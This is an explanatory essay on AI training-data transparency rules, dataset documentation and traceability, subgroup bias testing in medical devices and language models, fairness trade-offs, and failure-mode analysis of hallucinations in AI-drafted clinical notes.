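The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes its template as a "common minimal baseline". *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the six-page form has three parts. The first identifies the provider, the model and the broad types of data. The second lists the sources, including public and private datasets, web pages, user data and synthetic data (data that AI models generate). The third covers processing, such as the removal of illegal content. The Act asks for a broad summary rather than a technically detailed one, so the completed form is less detailed than an electronic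 component's datasheet.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Amendments in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but not this duty.

Compliance started slowly. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from other developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, and graded all five against a list of 242 criteria. The summary for Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public project, earned an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while Microsoft's document earned a D and an F. For example, where the form asked about the use of public data, Microsoft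 wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The researchers were not sure Microsoft intended the document as its legal summary.

In late August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, sent its first formal requests for information. The recipients included more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries or joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

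Since January 2026, California has required AI developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data covering 12 categories of information. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) finds the early disclosures vague. OpenAI's, for example, lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, user data and data from human labellers. A novelist cannot tell from this list whether OpenAI trained on her book, nor can a developer tell how well the data cover older people's speech. The AI company xAI has challenged the law, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech. A federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continued, and an appeals court had not ruled by 28 November 2026, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

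### Where the comparison with components weakens

Most entries in a dataset's datasheet are descriptions rather than numbers that a buyer can test, as a capacitor's limits are. A buyer of the speech dataset could check some transcripts against the stated 1% error rate, but could not tell from the recordings whether every speaker had consented. The advice on older speakers sets no threshold to test against. Gebru and colleagues accept that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, and that its creators cannot foresee every use.

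The effect of a dataset also depends on the model. An engineer can use a capacitor's figures to calculate much of a circuit's behaviour before building it, but no equation gives a model's error rate from a dataset's datasheet. The shortage of older speakers in the 400 hours of speech may matter a great deal if a developer trains a new model on the recordings, and much less if a developer uses them to adjust a model that has already learned from thousands of older people. This difference from electronics is one of degree, since small imperfections in a capacitor also matter more in some circuits than in others.

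Commercial incentives also differ. A capacitor's datasheet describes performance, so the manufacturer can keep its ceramic recipe secret. A dataset has few performance ratings, so its datasheet has to describe what went into it. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* explains that many companies regard their choice of training data, and how they clean it, as a trade secret. Disclosure can also help people sue. Wan and colleagues name copyright lawsuits as a reason for secrecy, and note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. But these pressures do not fully explain why companies withhold this information, since IBM disclosed every item about its data.

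Defenders of datasheets can reply that documentation is useful even if it cannot predict performance. In the speech example, one line about speakers' ages would have been enough to change the developer's plan. If the developer had missed it, an auditor investigating the bad transcripts could have used it to find a likely cause. Without such records, a developer may not know what its data contain. The UK's data protection regulator found that many developers do not sufficiently understand whether their training data include personal information, according to the National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*.

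Orr objects that a list of contents does not explain why developers chose them, and that documents written afterwards make improvised decisions look orderly. Datasheets that creators fill in as they work would plausibly preserve more of the reasons, but the uptake studies do not test this, because they count completed sections and disclosures rather than the mistakes that documentation prevented.

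### Tracing a faulty batch

Gebru and colleagues did not intend datasheets to track where data came from or which version a developer used. Manufacturers track parts in separate records, a practice known as lot traceability. A capacitor maker gives each batch, or lot, a number. The board maker records which lots went into which circuit boards, and a ventilator maker records which board went into each machine. If capacitors from one lot start to crack, the companies can follow these records to the affected ventilators and leave the others in service. They can also work backwards from a broken ventilator to the lot. The method fails if one company keeps no records or mixes several lots in the same bin.

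Data provenance records are the dataset counterpart of component datasheets. They show where each item came from, when and under what licence the developer collected it, and how software or people changed it. They can include a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Even a small change to the file almost certainly produces a different hash, so a developer can check whether two copies are identical by comparing their hashes.

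A bill of materials is a list of everything that goes into a product. For an AI product, a machine-readable version can list the model, any earlier model it was adapted from, the datasets and the software libraries, each with its version number. SPDX and CycloneDX, two open formats for software bills of materials, also have fields for models and datasets. If the creators of a speech dataset found that version 3 had mismatched transcripts, a company with complete records could quickly search for every product trained on that version. An entry such as "web pages, 2025" would be much less useful, because it lists billions of pages as a single lot.

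Records also have to carry over when one company builds on another's model. Blankvoort and colleagues gave the model Bielik a B+ for the transparency of its summary. But Bielik is adapted from a Mistral model, and the researchers found no summary from Mistral, so they could not trace the records further. Only seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed which other models theirs depended on.

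### Recalling data from a trained model

A recall is fairly simple while the data remain separate from the model. The electricity supplier's outdated Portuguese page was in a document collection that the letter tool searched, so staff can correct the page, check the tool's logs for every letter that drew on it, and write again to the customers who received them.

A fault is much harder to fix if it comes from a document in the training data. A technician can replace a cracked capacitor and leave the rest of the ventilator alone. But training spreads each document's influence across many weights, which other documents also affect, so there is no separate part to remove. Deleting the document from the dataset keeps it out of the next model's training but does not change the current model.

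The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the faulty data, but this can take months for a large model. If developers kept a copy of the model from before it was trained on any of the faulty batch, they can resume from that copy and save some time. This helps little if they shuffled the data, because some of the faulty documents will probably have appeared near the start of training.

A developer could also prepare for recalls by dividing the data at random into 20 parts, training a small model on each and combining their answers. If one document proved faulty, only one of the 20 models would need retraining. But each model would learn from only a twentieth of the data, which would tend to make it less accurate. The benefit also shrinks quickly as the number of faulty documents grows. With 20 of them scattered at random, the developer would have to retrain about 13 models on average.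 Removing one copy of a false claim would also leave any near-duplicates in place.

Researchers are also developing "machine unlearning", which includes methods that adjust a trained model's weights to reduce the influence of chosen data. This can take far less computation than retraining, but the result is hard to check. A model may stop repeating a passage when asked for it directly but still produce it when the request is worded differently.

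Releasing a corrected model does not replace the copies already in use. A ventilator maker can use serial numbers to identify and contact the hospitals that have faulty units, but a developer that has let anyone download its model's weights may not know who has them. Other companies may have adapted the faulty version for their own products or used its output to train new models.

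## Clinical research methods, applied to bias

A datasheet can record that a dataset contains few older speakers, but someone still has to measure how well the finished product works for them. Medical researchers often face this problem, because a drug or device can help most patients but fail a minority.

Clinical researchers try to recruit the kind of people who will later receive the treatment. A trial that excludes everyone over 75 gives little evidence about patients of 80. Researchers also choose the outcome they will measure in advance, usually recording it in a public register, so that they cannot measure 20 outcomes and publish the most flattering one. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on each of 20 unrelated outcomes, it will appear to work on at least one of them about 64% of the time. Researchers report results for subgroups, such as women or people with kidney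 disease, as well as overall. They also repeat the test at hospitals that had no part in developing the product. For AI, this can reveal whether a model has learned a shortcut that works only where it was trained. If one hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for its sickest patients, a model trained there may learn to recognise the machine instead of signs of disease.

All of this depends on a reference standard, a trusted way to establish the right answer for each patient. For an X-ray, the standard may be a panel of radiologists, who can disagree just as other annotators do.

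### How an average hides a gap

Suppose an AI tool looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its sensitivity is the share of pneumonia patients that it detects. Among 90% of these patients the sensitivity is 94%, but among the other 10%, who belong to a minority group, it is only 74%. The overall figure is

0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 74% = 92%

The tool misses 26 in every 100 minority patients with pneumonia, compared with 6 in every 100 others. A hospital that sees only the 92% figure would probably be satisfied.

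A random sample of 300 pneumonia patients would include about 30 from the minority. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of cases. With 30 cases, the margin is about 16 percentage points either way, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 58% to 90%, and the developer could not tell a small gap from a very large one. With 300 minority cases, the margin falls to about 5 points.

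All 300 patients must have pneumonia, which makes them much harder to recruit. If 5% of people sent for an X-ray have the disease, the developer needs X-rays from 6,000 minority patients, and a random sample of all patients would have to include 60,000 people. Researchers therefore often over-sample, which means recruiting more of a group than its share of the population and correcting for this when they calculate the overall result. Collecting only confirmed cases requires even fewer X-rays, but may leave out the mild cases that the tool is most likely to miss. The electricity supplier has an easier task, since every letter has a right answer, so 300 letters in Portuguese would be enough.

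### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines two wavelengths of light through it. It uses the amount absorbed to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen. The reference standard is a blood sample from an artery. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and manufacturers first developed the devices in populations with little racial diversity. The first reports of poorer performance in people with darker skin appeared nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*.

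In 2020, researchers compared oximeter readings with blood samples drawn within ten minutes. They looked for cases in which the oximeter showed an oxygen saturation of 92–96% but the blood sample showed less than 88%, a dangerous shortage that the device had missed. At the University of Michigan Hospital, this occurred in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In intensive care records from 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

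Earlier studies often found no problem, partly because of whom they recruited. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, identified 18 studies that compared patients' readings with blood samples. Nine reported no inaccuracy related to skin tone. The largest of these had 400 participants, only one of whom had dark skin.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, designed their study from the start to include enough people with darker skin. They tested five pulse oximeter models that England's National Health Service (NHS) had supplied to Covid patients at home. They registered their protocol in advance and calculated by simulation that 900 patients would give them at least a 90% chance of detecting a 1.5-percentage-point difference in average error between lighter and darker skin. They then recruited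 903 patients in 24 intensive care units, over-sampling people with darker skin. They measured the colour of each patient's hand with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that records colour, rather than relying on race, which is only a rough guide to skin tone.

On average, pulse oximeter readings were 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin. The NHS had told patients at home to seek medical help when the reading was 94% or lower, so a shift of one point matters a great deal for patients close to that threshold. Among measurements where the true saturation was 92% or less, the reading stayed above 94% in 1.2–26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6–62.2% for dark skin, depending on the oximeter model. False alarms became less common as skin tone darkened.

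The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. The team collected 5,656 blood samples, but only the 891 with a saturation of 92% or less determine how often a device misses low oxygen. All the patients were also on ventilators, so the devices may perform differently on people at home.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended testing oximeters on a range of skin tones since 2013, but manufacturers do not have to comply. The trade magazine Sleep Review reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins searched the summaries the FDA publishes when it clears an oximeter for sale. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the guidance. Some manufacturers may have run tests that the summaries omit, but buyers would have no way to know.

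The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is stricter. It recommends larger studies that assess skin tone with both a colour chart and an instrument, and a prominent statement on the label of any new device that performs comparably across skin tones. The guidance would not be binding even when final. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency listed finishing it among its second-tier priorities for the coming year.

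Manufacturers can reduce the error. Philips (2026) announced a redesigned sensor and says its accuracy differs by less than 0.5% between light-skinned and dark-skinned test groups.

Car crash tests similarly relied for decades mainly on a dummy with the build of an average man. The usual female dummy was largely a scaled-down version of it and represented a very small woman. A seat belt and airbag could therefore pass every test and still protect a woman of average size poorly. More tests with the same dummies would not have revealed the problem.

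### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

The US healthcare model described earlier, which used cost as a proxy for sickness, had a different fault. Optum made it, according to Healthcare Finance News. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the model's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital used them to choose patients for a programme that offered extra help from nurses and more appointments. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

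At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race as an input. But care for Black patients cost about $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. The reasons may include poorer access to care and less trust in doctors.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual health records from the year being predicted, which no algorithm could have had beforehand.

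A second experiment better shows what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained new models in the same way but with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. However, the second model was less effective at identifying high-cost patients, as those it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. A hospital that ran the programme mainly to save money might have preferred the original label, which Obermeyer and colleagues accept was a reasonable choice for that purpose.

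Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted conditions in each band.

The algorithm would have passed many conventional tests. A score is equally calibrated if its predictions match the average outcome at each level for every group. The algorithm's score nearly met this standard for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Recruiting more Black patients for the training data would have made the cost predictions more accurate without making cost a better measure of illness. An oximeter, by contrast, is designed to measure the right quantity, so researchers can compare its readings with a blood sample, find the groups for which they are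 wrong, and ask the manufacturer to improve the device.

A developer who registers the outcome in advance can still choose the wrong one, such as cost. Medical researchers have made the same mistake with surrogate outcomes, which are easier to measure than the outcome that matters to patients. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a large trial showed that the drugs increased deaths. The corresponding check for AI is to compare a model's scores with a separate measure of what its users want. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes this check, in which reviewers judge whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

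### Reporting guidelines for medical AI

Medical journals use checklists to make researchers report how they ran a study, and several of these checklists now have versions for AI. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials in which some patients receive care that involves an AI tool. Researchers must state the exact version of the tool, since an update can change the results. They must also explain how they selected the input data, how they handled poor-quality inputs, how people used the output and what errors the tool made. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as a test of the pneumonia tool against a panel of radiologists, and includes items on the dataset and possible bias.

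TRIPOD+AI applies to prediction models such as the care algorithm. It asks authors to define the outcome and explain why they chose it, describe any steps they took to make the model fair, and report performance for important subgroups. STANDING Together, which covers datasets, asks their creators to state which groups are present or missing and how they assigned people to groups. It also asks developers to check performance in groups at risk of worse results. Its documentation items resemble those in *Datasheets for Datasets* but focus more on who might be harmed.

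A study can follow every item and still describe a biased tool, because none of the four guidelines sets a pass mark. They also work only if authors and journals apply them. Experience with oximeters is not encouraging, but a journal has more power than the FDA's guidance did, because it can refuse to publish a paper until the authors supply the missing results.

### Changing only the patient's description

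Language models are harder to test by subgroup because the same model may suggest a diagnosis, choose a scan and write a letter. But researchers can give a model the same case twice with a single detail changed, which they can't do with a patient. If a model recommends a brain scan for a wealthy man with a headache and a painkiller for a poor man with the same symptoms, income is the likely explanation. Outputs also vary from run to run, so researchers need many cases to be sure.

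Omar, Soffer and colleagues used this method in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases and collected over 1.7 million answers, according to *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from the University of California, San Francisco. Each case came in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different descriptions of the patient (*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*). The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. All nine models showed these patterns.

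The researchers also tried instructions meant to reduce the bias. These worked in 67% of cases for one model, GPT-4o, so a hospital could not rely on them alone.

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) found that bias varied between three Chinese models and between tasks. Qwen recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and estimated that women needed less pain medication. Baichuan was more likely than the other two to leave out ethnic minorities when it wrote cases for medical students. A good result for one model on one task is therefore weak evidence about other models or tasks.

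Researchers have since applied the method to medical specialties. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) used simulated cases from a gastroenterology clinic. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used 100 emergency cases written for the study, and varied the amount of clinical detail as well as the description of the patient. Varying the detail is useful because a model might rely more on a patient's background when it has fewer symptoms to go on.

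A difference between two answers does not show which one is right. If a model recommends urgent care more often for homeless patients, it may be overtreating them or undertreating everyone else, so researchers still need doctors to judge each case. Some differences are medically appropriate, such as ordering a pregnancy test for a woman with abdominal pain. Real patients are also rarely described with an explicit label. A model may infer the same information from a name, an address or a way of writing, which all stay the same when a researcher changes only the label.

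The method would also have missed the fault in the care algorithm. That algorithm never received race as an input, so changing a patient's race would have left every score the same. To find this kind of bias, researchers need real patients and a record of how ill they were. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, from Mount Sinai, the institution behind the *Nature Medicine* experiment, describes plans to simulate longer clinical conversations and to try models in hospitals.

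### Combinations of traits and unrecorded groups

Critics of subgroup testing object that it finds only the gaps someone thought to look for. Suppose the pneumonia tool has 94% sensitivity for younger women and older men, but 74% for older women and younger men, with equal numbers of cases in all four groups. A developer who compares women with men, or older with younger patients, will find 84% sensitivity on both sides. The tool appears unbiased by sex or age, although its sensitivity is 20 points lower for half the patients with pneumonia.

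Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 groups, which would need 12,000 pneumonia cases at 300 each. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, even a fair tool will look biased against about two of the 40. Researchers usually compromise by choosing a few combinations in advance. For example, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) examined sex and race together in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, which tested language models for emergency triage (deciding which patients need care first). Obermeyer and colleagues classified all patients who identified as Black as Black, regardless of any other identities they reported, and acknowledged that this prevented them from studying such combinations.

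Groups that nobody records are even harder to check for bias. In the oximeter study by Martin and colleagues, the ethnic group of 166 of the 903 patients was unknown. The researchers could still include these patients in the main analysis because they had measured everyone's skin tone, the property that affects the device. When nobody knows which property matters, a developer can instead look for clusters among a tool's errors, and may find, for example, that many missed cases come from patients with a curved spine. The developer then has to test the tool on new cases from the suspected group, because a search through enough errors will always turn up some cluster.

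### When fairness measures conflict

A developer may face a difficult choice even with a complete set of measurements. Suppose a tool flags patients for treatment in two groups of 1,000 people each. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 500 | 200 |
| Ill patients flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 80% | 80% |
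| Share of ill patients flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Share of healthy patients flagged | 20% | 5% |

In both groups, the tool finds the same share of ill patients, and the same share of flagged patients are ill. But a healthy person in group A is four times as likely as one in group B to receive an unnecessary treatment. The developer could raise the false alarm rate in group B to 20%. The tool would then flag 160 healthy people there, and only half of the flagged patients in group B would be ill, a smaller share than in group A.

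Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, gives the general relationship:

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

where p is the share of the group that is ill (its base rate), v is the share of flagged patients who are ill and s is the sensitivity. If v and s are the same in both groups but p differs, the false alarm rates must differ too, unless the tool makes no false alarms at all.

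Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. Let x be the average score of the ill people in a group and y the average score of the healthy ones. If the score is calibrated, its average over the whole group equals the base rate, so

px + (1 − p)y = p

If x and y must be the same in both groups, the equation becomes x + y = 1 for group A, where p is 0.5, and x + 4y = 1 for group B, where p is 0.2. Both are true only if x is 1 and y is 0, so the score must identify every ill and healthy person perfectly. An imperfect score must fail at least one of the conditions whenever the base rates differ.

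The question arose from a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica called it biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than White defendants who did not reoffend to have received a high score. Its defenders replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk for Black and White defendants. Both findings could be correct, and more measurement would not have settled which mattered more.

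The choice of fairness measure depends on how the hospital uses the score. If a flag only prompts a nurse to call, a hospital may tolerate unequal false alarm rates to find the same share of ill patients in each group. If a flag leads to surgery, avoiding unnecessary treatment matters much more. Obermeyer and colleagues chose calibration for health because the programme was meant to direct help to the patients with the greatest needs. Statistics can show the drawbacks of each choice, but the hospital, its patients and its regulator have to decide which drawbacks are acceptable.

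A difference in base rates does not excuse every gap either. The recorded base rate may be wrong if doctors miss more cases in one group. The proofs rule out only equality on every measure at once, so a developer may still be able to reduce errors for everyone. The pneumonia tool's 74% sensitivity for the minority may result from having too few of their X-rays in its training data. Adding more could raise that figure without making the tool worse for anyone else.

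## Failure mode analysis, applied to hallucination in medical summaries

To decide which errors to fix first, a hospital needs to know how much harm each one can do as well as how often it occurs. A wrong dose may kill a patient even if it is much rarer than harmless errors such as a misspelt street name in a patient's record. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a way of ranking the possible failures of a process before they happen. Military engineers developed it for equipment, car makers adopted it, and hospitals now use it for procedures such as radiotherapy.

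A team first lists the steps of a process in order. For each step, it lists the failure modes, which are the specific ways the step can go wrong, and the effect of each on the patient. It then rates each failure mode for severity, frequency and detectability, usually from 1 to 10. A high detectability rating means people are likely to miss the failure until it does harm. In *Risk Management in Magnetic Resonance*, which applies the method to hospital scanners, the team multiplies the three ratings to get a score between 1 and 1,000. It then looks for the causes of the most critical failures, redesigns the process, tests the new version and plans how to maintain the improvement. Many hospitals call this scored version FMECA, where the C stands for "criticality".

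Some scales tie the ratings to measurable rates. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) gives the top frequency rating to failures that occur more than 5% of the time, and the top detectability rating to failures with more than a 20% chance of going unnoticed.

### Three entries for a clinic note

An AI scribe is software that records a consultation, transcribes it, and uses a language model to draft the clinician's note from the transcript. The clinician checks and signs the note, and other staff may act on it months later. The table shows three ways the drafting step can fail, with invented ratings.

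| Failure mode | Possible effect | Severity | Frequency | Detectability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented allergy: the note lists a penicillin allergy that nobody mentioned | A later doctor prescribes a less suitable antibiotic | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Omitted symptom: the patient mentions losing weight, but the note does not | Doctors diagnose a cancer months late | 7 | 6 | 8 | 336 |
| Wrong dose: the clinician says methotrexate once a week, but the note says once a day | Fatal poisoning | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |

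The omitted symptom has a detectability rating of 8 because nothing on the page indicates it, so the clinician has to remember the conversation to notice the omission. The wrong dose has a rating of 2 because the team expects the hospital's prescribing software to reject daily methotrexate, an arthritis drug that most patients take weekly.

The hospital would therefore deal with the omitted symptom first. For example, the software could show the clinician any symptoms that appear in the transcript but not in the draft. If this lowered the detectability rating from 8 to 4, the score would fall to 168. The severity rating would stay at 7, because a missed cancer is just as serious when it happens less often.

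One failure mode can have several causes, and each may need a different remedy. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) describes a methotrexate case in which the AI tool took the daily dose from a pill bottle with the wrong instructions rather than inventing it. The patient's medication history was also incomplete. In another case, a tool recommended an antibiotic for a child without using the child's weight to calculate the dose. The proposed safeguards include showing the dose per kilogram and checking it against a safe range before the tool makes a recommendation.

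*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) also distinguishes causes from failure modes. It reports 178 failures in a language model's reviews of 148 patients' medicines. A clinician graded the harm each failure would probably cause if staff followed the model's recommendation without checking it, which keeps severity separate from detectability.

### A scoring framework for generated summaries

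Researchers often count the errors in AI summaries without estimating the risk to patients. *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of clinical summaries. Half analysed failures, but only one analysed the risk to patients.

*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapted failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) to text generated by language models. Eight experts from several disciplines drew up a list of failure modes from published research and their own discussions. The final version has 14 failure modes, grouped into categories, and five-point scales for frequency, severity and detectability.

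The team tested the framework on 36 discharge summaries that GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, generated from the real records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals. Reviewers annotated the summaries independently in two rounds. By the second round, their agreement had improved to moderate to substantial on which failure modes were present, and to good on severity and detectability. They rated the framework's usability at 79.2 out of 100 on average.

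This was in effect a gauge study of the reviewers. It showed that different people can apply the scales in similar ways, but it did not show that a high rating predicts harm to patients. Thirty-six summaries of only four medical histories provide little evidence about how often the model fails, or whether the 14 failure modes would be enough for a children's ward or a psychiatric clinic.

### How often AI notes contain errors

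Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, carried out a much larger count. They had GPT-4 write notes from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations, using 18 configurations of prompts and processing steps, for a total of 450 notes and 12,999 sentences. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors marked a sentence as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and also marked relevant parts of the transcript that the note left out. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

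The doctors found hallucinations in 191 sentences (1.47%) and judged 84 of these (44%) major. About 43% of the hallucinations were fabrications. Another 30% were negations, which contradict something said in the consultation. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note for what colleagues and patients should do next.

The notes omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions (16.7%) were major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to affect patients' care. This is true of individual errors, but major omissions were more than three times as common as major hallucinations, averaging 0.64 per note compared with 0.19. The count may exaggerate the difference, because one omitted symptom can take up several sentences of the transcript.

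A low error rate per sentence can still affect many notes. Suppose a note has 50 sentences, each with the same independent chance of containing a hallucination. The chance that the note contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^50 ≈ 52%

For major hallucinations, the rate per sentence is 84/12,999, or about 0.65%, and the same formula gives a 28% chance that a note contains at least one. A clinician who signed 20 such notes a day would receive five or six drafts with a major hallucination. The notes in the study were shorter, averaging 29 sentences, which lowers the chance to 35% for any hallucination and 17% for a major one. Errors are probably not independent, since one confused conversation can lead to several. If they cluster, fewer notes contain errors, but those notes contain more of them.

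The 1.47% is an average over very different configurations, so a hospital cannot assume that it applies to the product it buys. In one configuration, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with four for a configuration without the extraction step. In another series of experiments, changes to the instructions reduced major omissions from 61 to zero.

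The best configurations may also perform worse on new consultations, because Asgari and colleagues refined their prompts on the same transcripts they used to measure the results. The researchers work at Tortus AI, which sells an AI scribe.

They tested only GPT-4, which dates from 2023. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists results for two other models. A system based on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, made one false statement and six omissions in 50 notes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated in 2 of 100 hospital summaries and omitted information in 25.

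The 2% for Gemini is a share of summaries and the 1.47% for GPT-4 is a share of sentences, so the two can't be compared directly. The comparable figure for GPT-4's notes would be about 35%. Some of this difference is probably because Gemini is a better model, and some may be because its summaries were checked less thoroughly. TechTarget, a trade publication, describes what appears to be the same Gemini study, in which physicians gave safety feedback on 100 summaries during a ten-week hospital trial. They rated about 88% of the unedited summaries as having no potential for harm, and one as likely to cause moderate harm.

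### Reports from clinics

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%.

The physicians also rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and a third left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed.

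At the same rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained a serious error before review. That estimate is rough because the physicians had volunteered for the pilot, most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested, and each judged only their own consultations, without a second rater. Serious hallucinations outnumbered serious omissions by nine to seven, whereas Asgari and colleagues found far more major omissions than major hallucinations. One possible reason is that their reviewers had a transcript, while the physicians relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit.

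*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a 16-week trial with 100 outpatient clinicians on the Gold Coast, Australia. Of the 43 who answered a survey, 47% reported hallucinations, and a fifth of those said they were frequent. Examples included drug allergies, medications, blood pressure readings and smoking habits that nobody had discussed.

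In the same trial, a senior clinician compared 18 AI notes with the notes clinicians had written for the same appointments. The AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, but slightly less accurate.

The 47% is the share of respondents who noticed at least one hallucination during the trial, so it cannot be compared with a rate per sentence or per note. The clinicians used the scribe for an average of 75 consultations each. If everyone had used it exactly 75 times, 47% of them would have seen a hallucination even if fewer than one note in 100 contained a noticeable one. At the Californian rate of 11.5%, practically all of them would have seen one. The Australian scribe may have been more accurate, or the staff may have missed or forgotten errors. Many also used the scribe much less than average, and more than half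 did not answer the survey.

*Beyond human ears* points out that studies also define hallucination differently, with some counting only factual inaccuracies and others including omissions. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) reports that published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, depending on the task and evaluation method. Asgari and colleagues reported the lowest rate in that range, so a vendor that quotes it alone is choosing the most flattering result.

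### Problems with the scores

A fatal overdose ranks last in the table of hypothetical ratings. It scores 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while the invented allergy, a much milder failure, scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A sample worksheet for AI scribes in *The Methodology*, by the consultancy Cortivus, also gives a more severe failure a lower score. An invented medication or dose has a severity of 9 and scores 252, while an omission from the patient's history has a severity of 6 and scores 336.

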